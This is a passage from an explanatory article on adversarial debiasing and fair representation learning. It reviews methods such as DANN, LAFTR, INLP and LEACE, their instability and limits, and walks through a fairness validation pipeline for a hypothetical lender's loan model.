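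Both gaps in error rates nearly closed, but the gap in false negative rates closed almost entirely because the debiased model missed more high-earning men. The number it missed rose from 1,194 to 1,416, while the number of high-earning women it missed fell only from 265 to 263, out of 590. If a high predicted income helped people get a loan, this part of the change would have barely helped high-earning women and would have hurt more than 200 high-earning men.

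The false positive rates moved closer together, falling for men and rising for women. The debiased model made 249 more mistakes among 16,281 people, and 191 of those were about women. Whether the extra false positives help or harm women depends on how the predictions are used. They also created a gap in precision, which had been almost the same for both sexes. Before debiasing, 73% of the women predicted to be high earners were high earners, but afterwards only 51% were. Because 11% of women and 30% of men are in the high bracket, Chouldechova's identity implies that a gap like this is unavoidable once the error rates match.

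Zhang and colleagues report that neither remaining difference in error rates is statistically significant. But the test data include only 590 high-earning women, so the true gap in false negative rates could be anywhere from about five percentage points in one direction to three in the other. *FFB* (2023), a later benchmark, plotted results from 27,568 training runs and found a trade-off between accuracy and fairness for adversarial debiasing and for the other methods it compared.

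The 2018 experiments also covered a protected attribute measured on a continuous scale instead of by group. A model completed word analogies, representing each word as a list of numbers, and the adversary estimated how far the answer lay along a "gender direction" in those numbers. For "he is to she as doctor is to", the model's closest answers were nurse, nanny and fiancée without debiasing, and nurse, obstetrician and pediatrician with it. Nurse stayed at the top because it was the word nearest to doctor in that collection even without the gender analogy.

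### Adversaries that read the representation

Other versions give the adversary the predictor's representation, the internal numbers it computes before its output. This idea is older than the 2018 method. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained four networks together. An encoder turns the inputs into a representation. From this representation, a predictor estimates the outcome, a decoder rebuilds the inputs, and an adversary guesses the protected attribute. The encoder learns to keep the predictor's and decoder's errors low and the adversary's high. The decoder is meant to keep the representation useful for other tasks. With no decoder or predictor, the encoder could defeat the adversary by giving everyone the same representation.

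Edwards and Storkey aimed only at demographic parity. They compared their method with an earlier one, which sorts people into clusters, on the Adult dataset and a set of US hospital records on diabetes patients. They tried 100 settings of each method on five random splits of the data, and their method balanced accuracy and parity significantly better across most of the range they tested. They also used an adversary to remove printed names from photographs of faces, without showing the model the same photograph with and without a name.

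#### Gradient reversal

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed a simple way to train such a model for a different purpose. They wanted a classifier trained on labelled data of one kind, such as book reviews, to work on unlabelled data of another kind, such as kitchen appliance reviews. In this example, their adversary guesses whether a review is about a book or an appliance. Fairness researchers use the same design, known as DANN, but their adversary guesses a demographic group instead.

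DANN puts a gradient reversal layer between the representation and the adversary. On the way forward, the layer passes the representation on unchanged. Training software then works backwards from the losses to find each weight's gradient, and on this backward pass the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by a negative number. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), which first described the layer, that number is $-\lambda$. The encoder's weights $\theta$ then change according to

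$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_P}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size. The adversary's own weights lie beyond the layer, so they still move in the direction that improves its guesses. This lets a developer train both models with standard software in a single procedure.

The formula is the 2018 update without the projection, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. This step can still help the adversary if $\lambda$ is too small, as the two-weight example showed.

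DANN did well in early tests on new kinds of data. In one, Ganin and colleagues used it to train a model on about 500,000 computer-generated images of numbers, then tested the model on photographs of house numbers. DANN closed almost 80% of the gap between a model trained only on generated images and one trained on labelled photographs. Medical researchers still compare new methods with it, as in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026).

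#### Conditional adversaries

DANN can discard useful information when base rates differ between groups. If a disease is more common in men, the signs of disease in an X-ray help the adversary predict the patient's sex, so training pushes the encoder to remove them. A class-conditional version, CDANN, avoids this by comparing men and women only among patients with the same true diagnosis.

According to Parikh and colleagues, DANN aims for marginal invariance, meaning that the representation has the same distribution in every group. Any decision based only on such a representation satisfies demographic parity. CDANN aims for class-conditional invariance, meaning that the representation has the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome. This implies equalized odds.

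In practice, the versions may not behave as designed. When Parikh and colleagues trained both versions on chest X-rays to detect edema (here, fluid in the lungs), the equalized-odds gap between the sexes averaged 7.4 percentage points with CDANN and 3.3 with DANN. They found a similar pattern for enlarged hearts. Neither version reached its goal, since new classifiers could still recover the patient's sex from the representations. However, *FAST-CAD* (2025), a study of stroke diagnosis, reports that similar classifiers fell to chance level after adversarial training.

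#### Representations for other people's models

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, considered an organisation that sells data to companies and can't control what they predict with it. Their method, LAFTR, produces a representation intended to make the buyers' models fair even if the buyers make no effort to be fair.

LAFTR scores the adversary differently. For demographic parity, it adds the share of each group that the adversary identifies correctly and subtracts 1. In the loan example, an adversary that guesses A for approved applicants and B for refused ones correctly identifies 62% of group A and 52% of group B. Its score is 0.62 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.14, which equals the gap in approval rates.

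Any classifier's decisions can also be used as guesses about group membership, so the best possible adversary must score at least as high as the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses the representation. If that adversary scores 0.05, no such classifier can have a gap above five percentage points. But the limit holds only for the best possible adversary, and a poorly trained one would make the representation look safer than it is. Madras and colleagues proved a similar limit for equalized odds, with an adversary that also receives the true outcome.

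Counting each group equally also matters when one group is small. With two equally large groups, the loan model's 14-point gap lets the adversary lower its cross-entropy by about 0.010. If group B made up only 5% of applicants, the same gap would lower it by about 0.002, so training would push the predictor much less strongly to close the gap. LAFTR's adversary would score 0.14 in both cases because it counts each group equally.

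Madras and colleagues tested transfer on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was whether a patient was over 70. They trained the encoder with a measure of overall illness as the outcome, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on its representations to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. They measured unfairness by adding the gaps between the two age groups in false positive and false negative rates. LAFTR had the lowest total on seven of the ten tasks, and its average was about 20% below that of classifiers trained directly on the original data. Large gaps remained on some tasks. For one group of metabolic conditions, LAFTR's total was 0.44, compared with 0.51 for the direct classifier.

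An adversary that received only the predictor's output, like the one in Zhang and colleagues, helped much less on the new tasks. It had stopped the original predictor's scores from revealing age, but the representation could still contain information about age that a new classifier might use. This is a good reason to give the adversary the representation if other people will build on it, but a weaker one when the developer controls the final decision.

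### Why the training is unstable

Ordinary training lowers one loss, but adversarial training changes two models at once, and each change to one alters the problem the other has to solve. Zhang and colleagues called the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings quickly made it diverge. On the Adult dataset, their first attempts got stuck where small changes brought no improvement, and often produced models closer to demographic parity than to the intended equalized odds.

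They got better results by increasing $\alpha$ during training, setting it to $\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, and shrinking the predictor's step size in proportion to $1/t$. Between step 100 and step 10,000, $\alpha$ rises from 10 to 100, so the adversary counts for ten times as much relative to the task. The step size also falls a hundredfold, so the adversary's effect on each weight update becomes ten times smaller. The changes to the weights can then die out instead of growing until training breaks down.

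Training also depends on the relative strength of the two models. Edwards and Storkey explain that an adversary that is too good produces very weak gradients for the encoder. If it predicts everyone's group with near certainty, a small change in the representation hardly affects its predictions. An adversary that is too poor produces gradients that carry no useful information. Edwards and Storkey usually alternated single training steps for the adversary and the encoder. They also tried pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy was above 90% and the encoder's training when the adversary's accuracy was below 60%, which sometimes helped.

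Ganin and colleagues dealt with the early stage by raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 according to

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The value is 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by halfway. The encoder can therefore largely ignore the adversary while its guesses are still mostly noise. The adversary itself trains at full speed from the beginning. More recently, *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes training the classifier and the adversary separately first, then adjusting $\lambda$ automatically once they train together.

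Increasing the adversary's weight in training doesn't reliably make a model fairer. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) tried three weights in a recommender system. The smallest, 0.001, roughly doubled the paper's measure of demographic parity and reduced overall usefulness by 2.1%. At 0.01 every measure got worse, and at 0.1 training became unstable, with both accuracy and parity lower than at 0.001.

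*Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) reports a related problem with using an adversary to remove errors from predictions that researchers then use to estimate causal effects. The estimates were usually closer to the truth than those from a standard model, but sometimes the standard model did better. The paper suggests that adding the adversary may make the loss less smooth. It also notes that the method seems feasible only for models trained with gradients, which excludes ordinary decision trees.

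There is a simpler alternative for developers who only need fair outputs. Madras and colleagues showed that, with their way of scoring, a perfect adversary that sees only predictions and outcomes has the same effect as adding the fairness gap directly to the predictor's loss. A direct penalty needs no second model. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compared a penalty of this general kind with adversarial debiasing on Adult:

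| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6% ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0% ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

The developers of the penalty ran this comparison, and they may have put more effort into tuning their own method. But the adversarial results vary so widely that two teams could follow the same procedure and reach opposite conclusions about whether it works. The 2018 result on Adult, with gaps of about one point or less, came from a single debiased model, so it doesn't show how often another attempt would do as well.

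## Whether hiding group membership makes a model fair

Adversarial debiasing assumes that training against an adversary removes information about people's groups, and that a model without this information will treat the groups fairly. Both assumptions often fail, and either can fail alone. A model can have small fairness gaps even if it reveals almost everyone's group, and large gaps even if it hides group membership well.

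### Checking the adversary with a fresh classifier

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether developers can rely on the adversary's accuracy during training to measure leakage, meaning the group information that a probe could still recover from the finished model. They trained models on roughly 160,000 tweets, either to classify a tweet as positive or negative or to predict whether it mentioned another user. An adversary was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the encoder's representation, while a gradient reversal layer, as in DANN, trained the encoder to prevent this. Each group supplied half of the tweets, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

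In the model trained to predict sentiment while hiding race, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the model and trained a probe with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets. The probe reached 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

| Task and hidden attribute | Probe's accuracy without adversarial training | Probe's accuracy after it |
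|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary ended near 50% in all four cases. For gender and age, it looked completely defeated even though the training had lowered the probe's accuracy by only about two points. (Race was easier to detect because the dataset's creators had inferred it partly from the wording of the tweets.)

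If a company used that probe's 56%-accurate guesses as decisions, its approval rates for the two groups would differ by 12 percentage points. With 63.1% accuracy, the gap would be 26 points. So the leftover information is enough for someone else to build a quite unfair model on the representation.

### Why defeating one adversary does not defeat them all

The proof that a defeated adversary guarantees fairness assumes an adversary that guesses the group as well as possible. A real adversary has to learn while the representation keeps changing. Suppose an encoder gives group A a positive number and group B a negative one. The adversary learns this rule, so the encoder swaps the signs, and the adversary gets nearly everyone wrong until it learns the new rule. Its accuracy could average about 50% over many swaps, even though the number always reveals the group. A probe can learn the rule more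 easily because it is trained after the representation has stopped changing.

The adversary may also be unable to use some patterns. Suppose the encoder assigns 1 to half of group A, −1 to the other half, and 0 to everyone in group B. The average is zero in both groups, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns to ignore the number, but a classifier that can square it identifies everyone's group.

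Elazar and Goldberg couldn't fully explain their result, but they ruled out the possibility that the encoder had learned to hide race, gender and age only in the tweets it trained on. If it had, probes should have failed on those tweets. But probes trained on 90% of them and tested on the rest had accuracies between 58% and 64%. They also found that tweets for which the probes consistently identified the writer's race tended to contain rarer words. Training may not have adjusted the model's handling of those words often enough to remove the clues.

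A stronger adversary helped only sometimes. In the sentiment task, five adversaries together lowered the probe's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the model never learned to judge sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg also tried a more realistic dataset in which positive tweets came mostly from one group and negative tweets from the other. There, the probe's accuracy was 61% with the standard adversary and 59% with five adversaries, but between 64% and 69% with larger ones. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers never to rely on the adversary's own score and to check it with a separate classifier, preferably on new data.

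### Linear erasure

Some methods avoid this contest by editing the representation of a finished model. INLP, which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced, trains a linear classifier to predict the group, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats with a new classifier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single step, based on the difference between the groups' averages, gives similar protection to many rounds of INLP.

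*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. Writing $X$ for the representation and $G$ for the group, it proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about the group exactly when

$$E[X \mid G=A] = E[X \mid G=B],$$

which means that every number in the representation has the same average in both groups. "Learn nothing" means that a linear classifier trained with any standard (convex) loss does no better than one that ignores the representation. The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with group, and undoes the rescaling.

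LEACE offers a guarantee that adversarial training doesn't, but the guarantee is narrow. In the example with the numbers 1, −1 and 0, the two groups' averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. A lender that approved everyone above 0.5 would then approve half of group A and nobody in group B. When Parikh and colleagues applied LEACE to a model that read chest X-rays, other kinds of probe could still identify the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.96, the same as before. They tried it in only one training run and don't treat the result as a judgment of the method in general.

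He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, also found that information about group membership can remain among people with the same true outcome, even when the groups' overall averages match. In the loan example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. Suppose repayers score 10 points higher than defaulters in each group. If repayers had the same score in both groups, and so did defaulters, group A's average would be 2 points higher because a larger share of its members would repay. An eraser that equalises the averages but keeps the 10-point difference must therefore move group B up by 2 points relative to group A. Repayers in group B then score higher than repayers in group A, and so do defaulters in group B compared with defaulters in group A. Anyone who knows a person's outcome can use this difference to guess their group.

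He and colleagues proved that when the outcome and the attribute are associated, a linear eraser can hide the attribute overall or within each outcome, but it can do both only by destroying the linear signal that predicts the outcome. As the proof predicted, they found that information about the attribute remained after erasure in four image models tested on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In chest X-rays, a model could still detect after LEACE whether patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. An ordinary check that ignored diagnosis would have missed this.

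### When removing more information leaves larger gaps

A representation that reveals less about group membership doesn't necessarily produce fairer decisions. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) compared INLP with adversarial training. A probe predicted the protected attribute from the hidden representation with 67% accuracy after INLP and 84% after training with one adversary. But INLP left larger gaps between groups, at 25 percentage points compared with 13 for true positive rates, and 41 compared with 29 for false positive rates. INLP was also less accurate at the main task, at 69% compared with 74%.

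One likely reason is that a classifier uses only part of its representation. Group information that the classifier ignores raises the probe's score without affecting any decisions. Consistent with this, the probe was less accurate on the model's output with the adversary (61%) than with INLP (66%).

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, tested INLP and a successor called RLACE on models that predict people's occupations from short biographies. Their summary measure of the gaps in true positive rates between men and women was 0.136 for an ordinary model and 0.131 after either method. Deleting pronouns, names and similar words from the biographies lowered it to 0.123. The erasure methods did better on sentiment in tweets, where RLACE reduced the gap between racial groups from 0.267 to 0.142. In another model, INLP reduced that gap by two-thirds, but accuracy fell from 78% to 63%.

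Removing group information is a more natural goal for privacy than for fairness. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, studied attempts by outsiders to infer race or sex from a model's predictions and found adversarial debiasing to be an effective defence. It protects people when the model's predictions about them become public, but not when a company shares the model's internal representations of them.

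### What an invariant representation implies

Parikh and colleagues argue that even if a method removed all information about group membership from the representation, the resulting model could still be unfair, and sometimes less fair than before. Marginal invariance, which DANN aims for, implies demographic parity, and class-conditional invariance, which CDANN aims for, implies equalized odds. When base rates differ between groups and predictions are informative but imperfect, a model can't satisfy both criteria, and it can't satisfy either one together with calibration by group. A developer who makes the representation invariant is therefore choosing one criterion and giving up the others.

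Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that none of these points is new by itself. Their contribution is to connect them. The connection matters because removing group information, in its most common form, commits developers to demographic parity and to the minimum error that parity imposes when base rates differ, though developers often describe this step as a neutral precaution.

By the same argument, a successful probe is weak evidence of unfairness. A loan model's representation might contain only whether the applicant will repay, which is all the lender needs to know. A probe that guessed group A for every repayer and group B for every defaulter would still be right 60% of the time, because more people in group A repay.

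### Tests on census data, credit records and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tested their argument on five tabular datasets (Adult, COMPAS, Taiwanese credit records, US crime statistics and a Dutch census) and two chest X-ray tasks. In some conditions they widened the difference in base rates by removing people with the positive outcome from the group where it was rarer. The table shows results for the Dutch census, where the task was to predict who had a high-level occupation. After the researchers removed half of the women with high-level occupations, the base rates in the training data were 20% for women and 62% for men.

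| | Ordinary model | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for occupation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe's AUC for sex | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Probe's AUC for sex among people with the same outcome | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Precision gap | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The ordinary model was already close to equalized odds. Marginal invariance almost eliminated the demographic parity gap, but it created a large gap in error rates and made the model much less accurate. It hid sex in the population as a whole but not among people with the same outcome, the same pattern He and colleagues found with LEACE. With the natural base rates of 33% and 63%, the equalized-odds gap under marginal invariance was still 0.27, so the altered data don't explain most of the gap.

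These models used normalizing flows instead of adversaries. A normalizing flow reshapes one probability distribution into another, and the fair version makes the two groups' distributions similar. Because the method estimates those distributions, the researchers could roughly calculate the best that any classifier could do at guessing the group. For the marginal version on the Dutch data, that limit was a balanced accuracy of 51%, so the bad results don't come from a failure to hide sex.

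Marginal invariance made error rates less equal in four of the five tabular datasets, as measured by the equalized-odds gap, but more equal in COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. In edema, for example, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.05. This is consistent with the theory, which rules out a gap of zero but not the reduction of a large gap.

The comparison can also depend on the threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose thresholds that balanced the two kinds of error on validation data. On the Adult dataset, this gave equalized-odds gaps of 0.40 with marginal invariance and 0.28 without it. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the gaps were 0.06 and 0.39, which reverses the result. But the marginally invariant model then predicted a high income for very few people, which left little room for a gap.

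Class-conditional invariance looks much better in the main results. It reduced the equalized-odds gap in six of the seven tasks and never lowered the AUC by more than 0.03. However, the individual training runs listed in an appendix are less favourable. On Adult, the gap is 0.08 in the main results but between 0.41 and 0.48 in the individual runs, which is worse than the ordinary model's. On the Dutch data, it is 0.03 in the main results and 0.06 or 0.07 in the individual runs. The two sets may come from different settings. The figures for marginal invariance agree in both places, so the evidence against it is firmer than the evidence for the class-conditional version.

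#### Adversarial training on the X-rays

Parikh and colleagues had started with DANN and CDANN. They tried eight adversary strengths, with five runs each, but neither method hid the patient's sex. In the reported results, probes identified sex with an AUC of about 0.95, and the models' diagnostic AUC stayed at about 0.84. In a smaller trial, an ensemble of adversaries at its strongest setting lowered the probe's AUC to 0.52, with some loss of diagnostic accuracy.

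DANN's small equalized-odds gap for edema is therefore not evidence that training removed information about group membership. Parikh and colleagues suggest that in some earlier studies, improvements attributed to invariance happened because the information was only partly removed.

### Two groups of patients with different severity

Class-conditional invariance treats everyone with the same recorded outcome as interchangeable. Parikh and colleagues point out that this can hide medically important differences, such as how ill patients are.

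Suppose a disease is equally common in groups A and B, but 20% of the patients in group A have a severe form, compared with 60% in group B. Class-conditional invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution among the patients in both groups. If it marks 40% of the patients in each group as severe, some of the marks must be wrong:

| Of 100 patients with the disease | Group A | Group B |
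|---|---|---|
| Severe, marked severe | 20 | 40 |
| Severe, marked mild | 0 | 20 |
| Mild, marked severe | 20 | 0 |
| Mild, marked mild | 60 | 40 |

If the model detects the disease in everyone who has it and nobody else, it satisfies equalized odds. But if a hospital used the marks to decide whom to treat first, it would delay treatment for a third of the severely ill patients in group B, and half of the patients it prioritized in group A would have mild disease. A fairness test based only on whether patients have the disease would miss these errors.

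The encoder could avoid these mistakes by discarding severity, so that every patient with the disease looked the same. That would treat the groups alike, but doctors would lose the information. Recording severity as part of the outcome would solve this problem, although patients also differ in ways nobody has recorded.

### Fair networks that infer people's groups

The encoder in this example can mark equally ill patients differently only if it detects which group they belong to. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) that networks can learn to detect group membership when developers train them to be fair.

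Lohaus and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities to predict labels such as "smiling" or "attractive", and added a penalty for violating demographic parity. The networks never received the protected attribute as an input. For each of 72 pairs of a predicted label and a protected attribute, the researchers varied the strength of the penalty and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from the network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover. In the network that predicted attractiveness, the probe's accuracy for gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

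This is less strange than it sounds. The most accurate way to equalise selection rates is to use a different cutoff for each group, and a network that isn't told the group has to infer it. To test this explanation, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, a score $f(x)$ for the task and a guess $g(x)$ at the group, and combined them:

$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\, g(x) + a_2.$$

The number $a_1$ sets how much the model adds to or subtracts from someone's score because of their apparent group. With suitable values of $a_1$ and $a_2$, this openly group-based model reproduced the fair network's decisions about as closely as a second fair network did when trained from a different random start.

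Lohaus and colleagues then tested what would happen if a person appeared to belong to the other group. They replaced each person's $g(x)$ with a typical value from that group, and in the fairest networks up to 30% of decisions changed. Retraining from another random start changed only about 7%. For "smiling", where the penalty had reduced the parity gap only slightly, few decisions changed. In that case, they couldn't tell whether the network was treating people differently because of their gender.

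In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A 1991 amendment to the federal employment discrimination statute forbids using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, even to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks like theirs probably break such rules in many settings, since a cutoff based on inferred gender is still based on gender. This is a legal argument rather than a court ruling, and they want the law changed to permit such methods.

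They tested a direct penalty and a method that alters the training labels. They don't expect the same result from training with an adversary that reads the representation, because that training is meant to remove group information from the final layer, but they leave open whether such networks infer the group in earlier layers. There is less reason to expect a different result with an adversary that sees only the output, because it has much the same effect as a direct penalty. The debiased model in the 2018 simulation even used the group label directly.

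### When removing group information can help

Removing group information can make a model more accurate if the information is misleading. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, worked out when this could happen. They call removal effective if it takes out group information that an ordinary model would encode, and harmless if it discards nothing that helps predict the outcome in the test data.

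They assume an ideal ordinary model, which encodes group information only if it helps to predict the outcome in the training data. If the test data follow the same distribution, that information helps there too, so removing it does harm. Removal can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the test data differ from the training data. A developer needs a reason to think that a link between group and outcome will disappear once the model is in use.

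Jones and colleagues tested this on medical images of chests, skin and eyes, with 660 training runs covering ordinary models and two adversarial methods. When the training and test images came from the same source, their main adversarial method never did noticeably better than ordinary training for either group. They then added one of three biases to one group's training images and tested the models on unaltered images:

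- **Presentation:** they corrupted the group's images, so that the disease looked different.
- **Prevalence:** they removed some of the group's images, which changed how common the disease was.
- **Annotation:** they gave some of the images the wrong diagnosis.

Adversarial training helped the affected group only when the bias was in presentation and a model could easily tell the groups apart. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it made accuracy substantially worse for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that in that case the signs of group membership may overlap with the signs of disease, so the encoder can't remove one without the other.

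A developer needs test data without the bias to show that removal works, but a developer who had such data could train on them instead. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the original images as unbiased and adding biases to them, though they accept that these artificial biases probably don't capture the complexity of real ones.

### The case for partial removal

Real models differ from the ideal one in this proof because they learn from limited data and can pick up group information that doesn't help. In their experiments, Parikh and colleagues found that ordinary models encoded the protected attribute more strongly than accurate prediction required, which creates a risk that a model will use sex or race as a shortcut instead of looking for signs of disease. They therefore recommend reducing group information to the lowest level that still allows accurate, robust and fair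 predictions.

Their X-ray results show how this could work. The table gives the results for edema as they increased the strength of marginal invariance.

| | Ordinary model | Medium strength (0.50) | High strength (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic AUC | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.830 |
| Demographic parity gap | 14.7 points | 7.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Equalized-odds gap | 10.2 points | 1.9 points | 4.8 points |

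In the test images, edema was about 10 percentage points more common in men, partly because the researchers had removed half of the positive images of women. A model with equal error rates would have a demographic parity gap somewhat smaller than that. The ordinary model's gap was nearly 15 points, so it exaggerated the difference between the sexes. Debiasing at medium strength removed most of the exaggeration. At high strength, it also removed much of the real difference, and the gap in error rates widened again. The results for enlarged hearts followed the same pattern.

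Even medium strength made calibration worse. The model's average over- or underestimation of risk differed between the sexes by about 6 percentage points, up from 1. No strength works on every dataset. On the Dutch data, the equalized-odds gap stayed near its original level at low strengths and then rose, and on Adult every strength gave a larger gap than ordinary training. Developers have to measure the fairness gaps directly to find a suitable strength, because they can't identify it from the accuracy of the adversary or the probe.

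Parikh and colleagues advise against marginal invariance unless base rates are nearly equal, and prefer the class-conditional version when the true outcomes are available. They add that a developer who only needs fair decisions doesn't have to alter the whole representation. On the Dutch data, making only the final score independent of sex reduced the demographic parity gap as much as making the whole representation independent, with an AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.71. The equalized-odds gap was still 0.26.

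## How adversarial debiasing is used in a validation pipeline

Adversarial debiasing changes a model but doesn't test whether the result is fair. The tests are part of a validation pipeline, which consists of the checks between training and use and the monitoring that follows. Developers can use adversarial debiasing to repair a model that has failed a bias test, or to produce several candidate models from the start. They can also train a new adversary on a finished model's scores to probe the model without changing it.

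### Setting the limits and dividing the data

Suppose the lender from the earlier example wants a new loan model. It chooses equal opportunity as its criterion because it thinks the worst mistake is refusing people who would repay. It allows the true positive rates of groups A and B to differ by up to five percentage points, and allows debiasing to lower accuracy by up to one percentage point. It pre-registers both limits by writing them down before training.

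The lender has 50,000 applications, half from each group, and knows who repaid because it lent to everyone during a trial period. Few lenders would do this, and without such a trial the lender would again face the selective labels problem.

It divides the applications at random, keeping the same mix of groups and outcomes in each part:

| Part | Applications | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30,000 | Train the predictor and adversary |
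| Validation | 8,000 | Choose the adversary's strength and the approval threshold |
| Probe | 4,000 | Train and test new classifiers that guess the group |
| Test | 8,000 | Check the chosen model once |

These proportions are a judgement call. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a survey of the field, found no papers that measured how such choices affect a model's fairness.

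The size of the test part limits how small a gap the lender can certify. The test part contains 2,400 repayers from group A and 1,600 from group B, so the measured gap will typically be about one point away from the true one. To be 95% confident that the true gap is below five points, the lender needs a measured gap below about 3.3 points.

Debiasing can be pointless on a small dataset because the measured gap can vary so much between training runs. In *FFB*, ordinary models trained on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people had an average equalized-odds gap of 14 points between the sexes, with a standard deviation of 12 points across ten runs. A lender with so few records should collect more before trying to debias a model.

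### Choosing among candidate models

The lender trains an ordinary model and several debiased ones, with different values of $\alpha$, the strength of the adversary's influence. The adversary sees only repayers' scores because the criterion is equal opportunity. The lender trains five models at each setting, from different random starts, because adversarial training is unstable. These are invented averages on the validation data:

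| $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Repayers approved (A, B) | Gap | Defaulters approved (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 86.0% | 92%, 83% | 9 points | 20%, 14% |
| 0.1 | 85.7% | 91%, 86% | 5 points | 20%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 85.2% | 90%, 88% | 2 points | 20%, 18% |
| 1 | 82.7% | 86%, 87% | 1 point | 21%, 21% |

The ordinary model does not meet the fairness limit, and the model trained with the strongest adversary loses too much accuracy. At a setting of 0.3, the models meet both limits with some room to spare. If no setting had met both, the lender would have had to find better data, try another method or give up on the model. Loosening the tolerance at that point would have defeated the purpose of committing to it earlier.

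The lender will use one model rather than an average of five, so it picks one of the models trained at 0.3. That model's validation result probably overstates how good it is, because the lender chose it for that result. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of six points and the validation data measure each gap with a typical error of one point. If the errors were independent, the best-looking model would appear to have a gap of about four points. The effect is smaller in practice because the lender measures every model on the same applicants, which makes the errors correlated. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) also warns that a model that meets a fairness limit on validation data may miss it on test data or in use.

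### Probing the finished model

Next, the lender freezes the model, trains new classifiers on half of the probe data to predict a repayer's group from the model's score, and tests them on the other half. The probe data must include only people the model wasn't trained on, because its scores for people in the training data may reveal more or less about their group than its scores for other people.

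The two-point gap in approvals implies that a probe can be right about 51% of the time, if both groups count equally. If the best probe were right 58% of the time, some other way of turning the scores into decisions would produce a 16-point gap among repayers. That would be a good reason to retrain the model with a stronger adversary if the lender might later move its threshold or sell the scores to other companies. If the threshold is fixed and nobody else will use the scores, the lender could accept the model and record the leakage.

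A reassuring probe result is weaker evidence because the half used for testing contains only about 1,000 repayers, so the measured accuracy could easily be off by three points either way. The lender could detect leakage at 58% accuracy but couldn't distinguish 51% from 53%.

### The final test and what follows

The lender now runs the model on the test data for the first time. If the measured gap is 2.4 points, the true gap is probably below 4.1, and the model passes. A measured gap of 4 points would fail even though it is below the tolerance, because the true gap could be as large as 5.7.

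After a failed test, the lender can go back to training, but it shouldn't keep testing new versions on the same data, because it would then be using the test results to choose a model, as it already did with the validation results. A model with a true gap of exactly five points has a 5% chance of passing. If the lender tried ten such models and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. The lender needs either new test data for each attempt or a stricter limit that accounts for the number of attempts.

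The test applicants came from the same source as the training applicants. External validation uses applicants from a place not represented in the training data, such as a region where the lender has just opened branches. If the gap is much larger there, the lender should retrain the model or use it only in the original region.

The lender's report should describe every model it tried, including the failures, because a gap of 2.4 points is less convincing after 40 attempts than after one. It should also include measures the lender didn't set limits for, such as the impact ratio. On the validation data, the model with the chosen settings approves 62% of group A and 46% of group B, a ratio of 0.74. The ordinary model's ratio was 0.66, so debiasing helped, but the new model would still fail the four-fifths rule.

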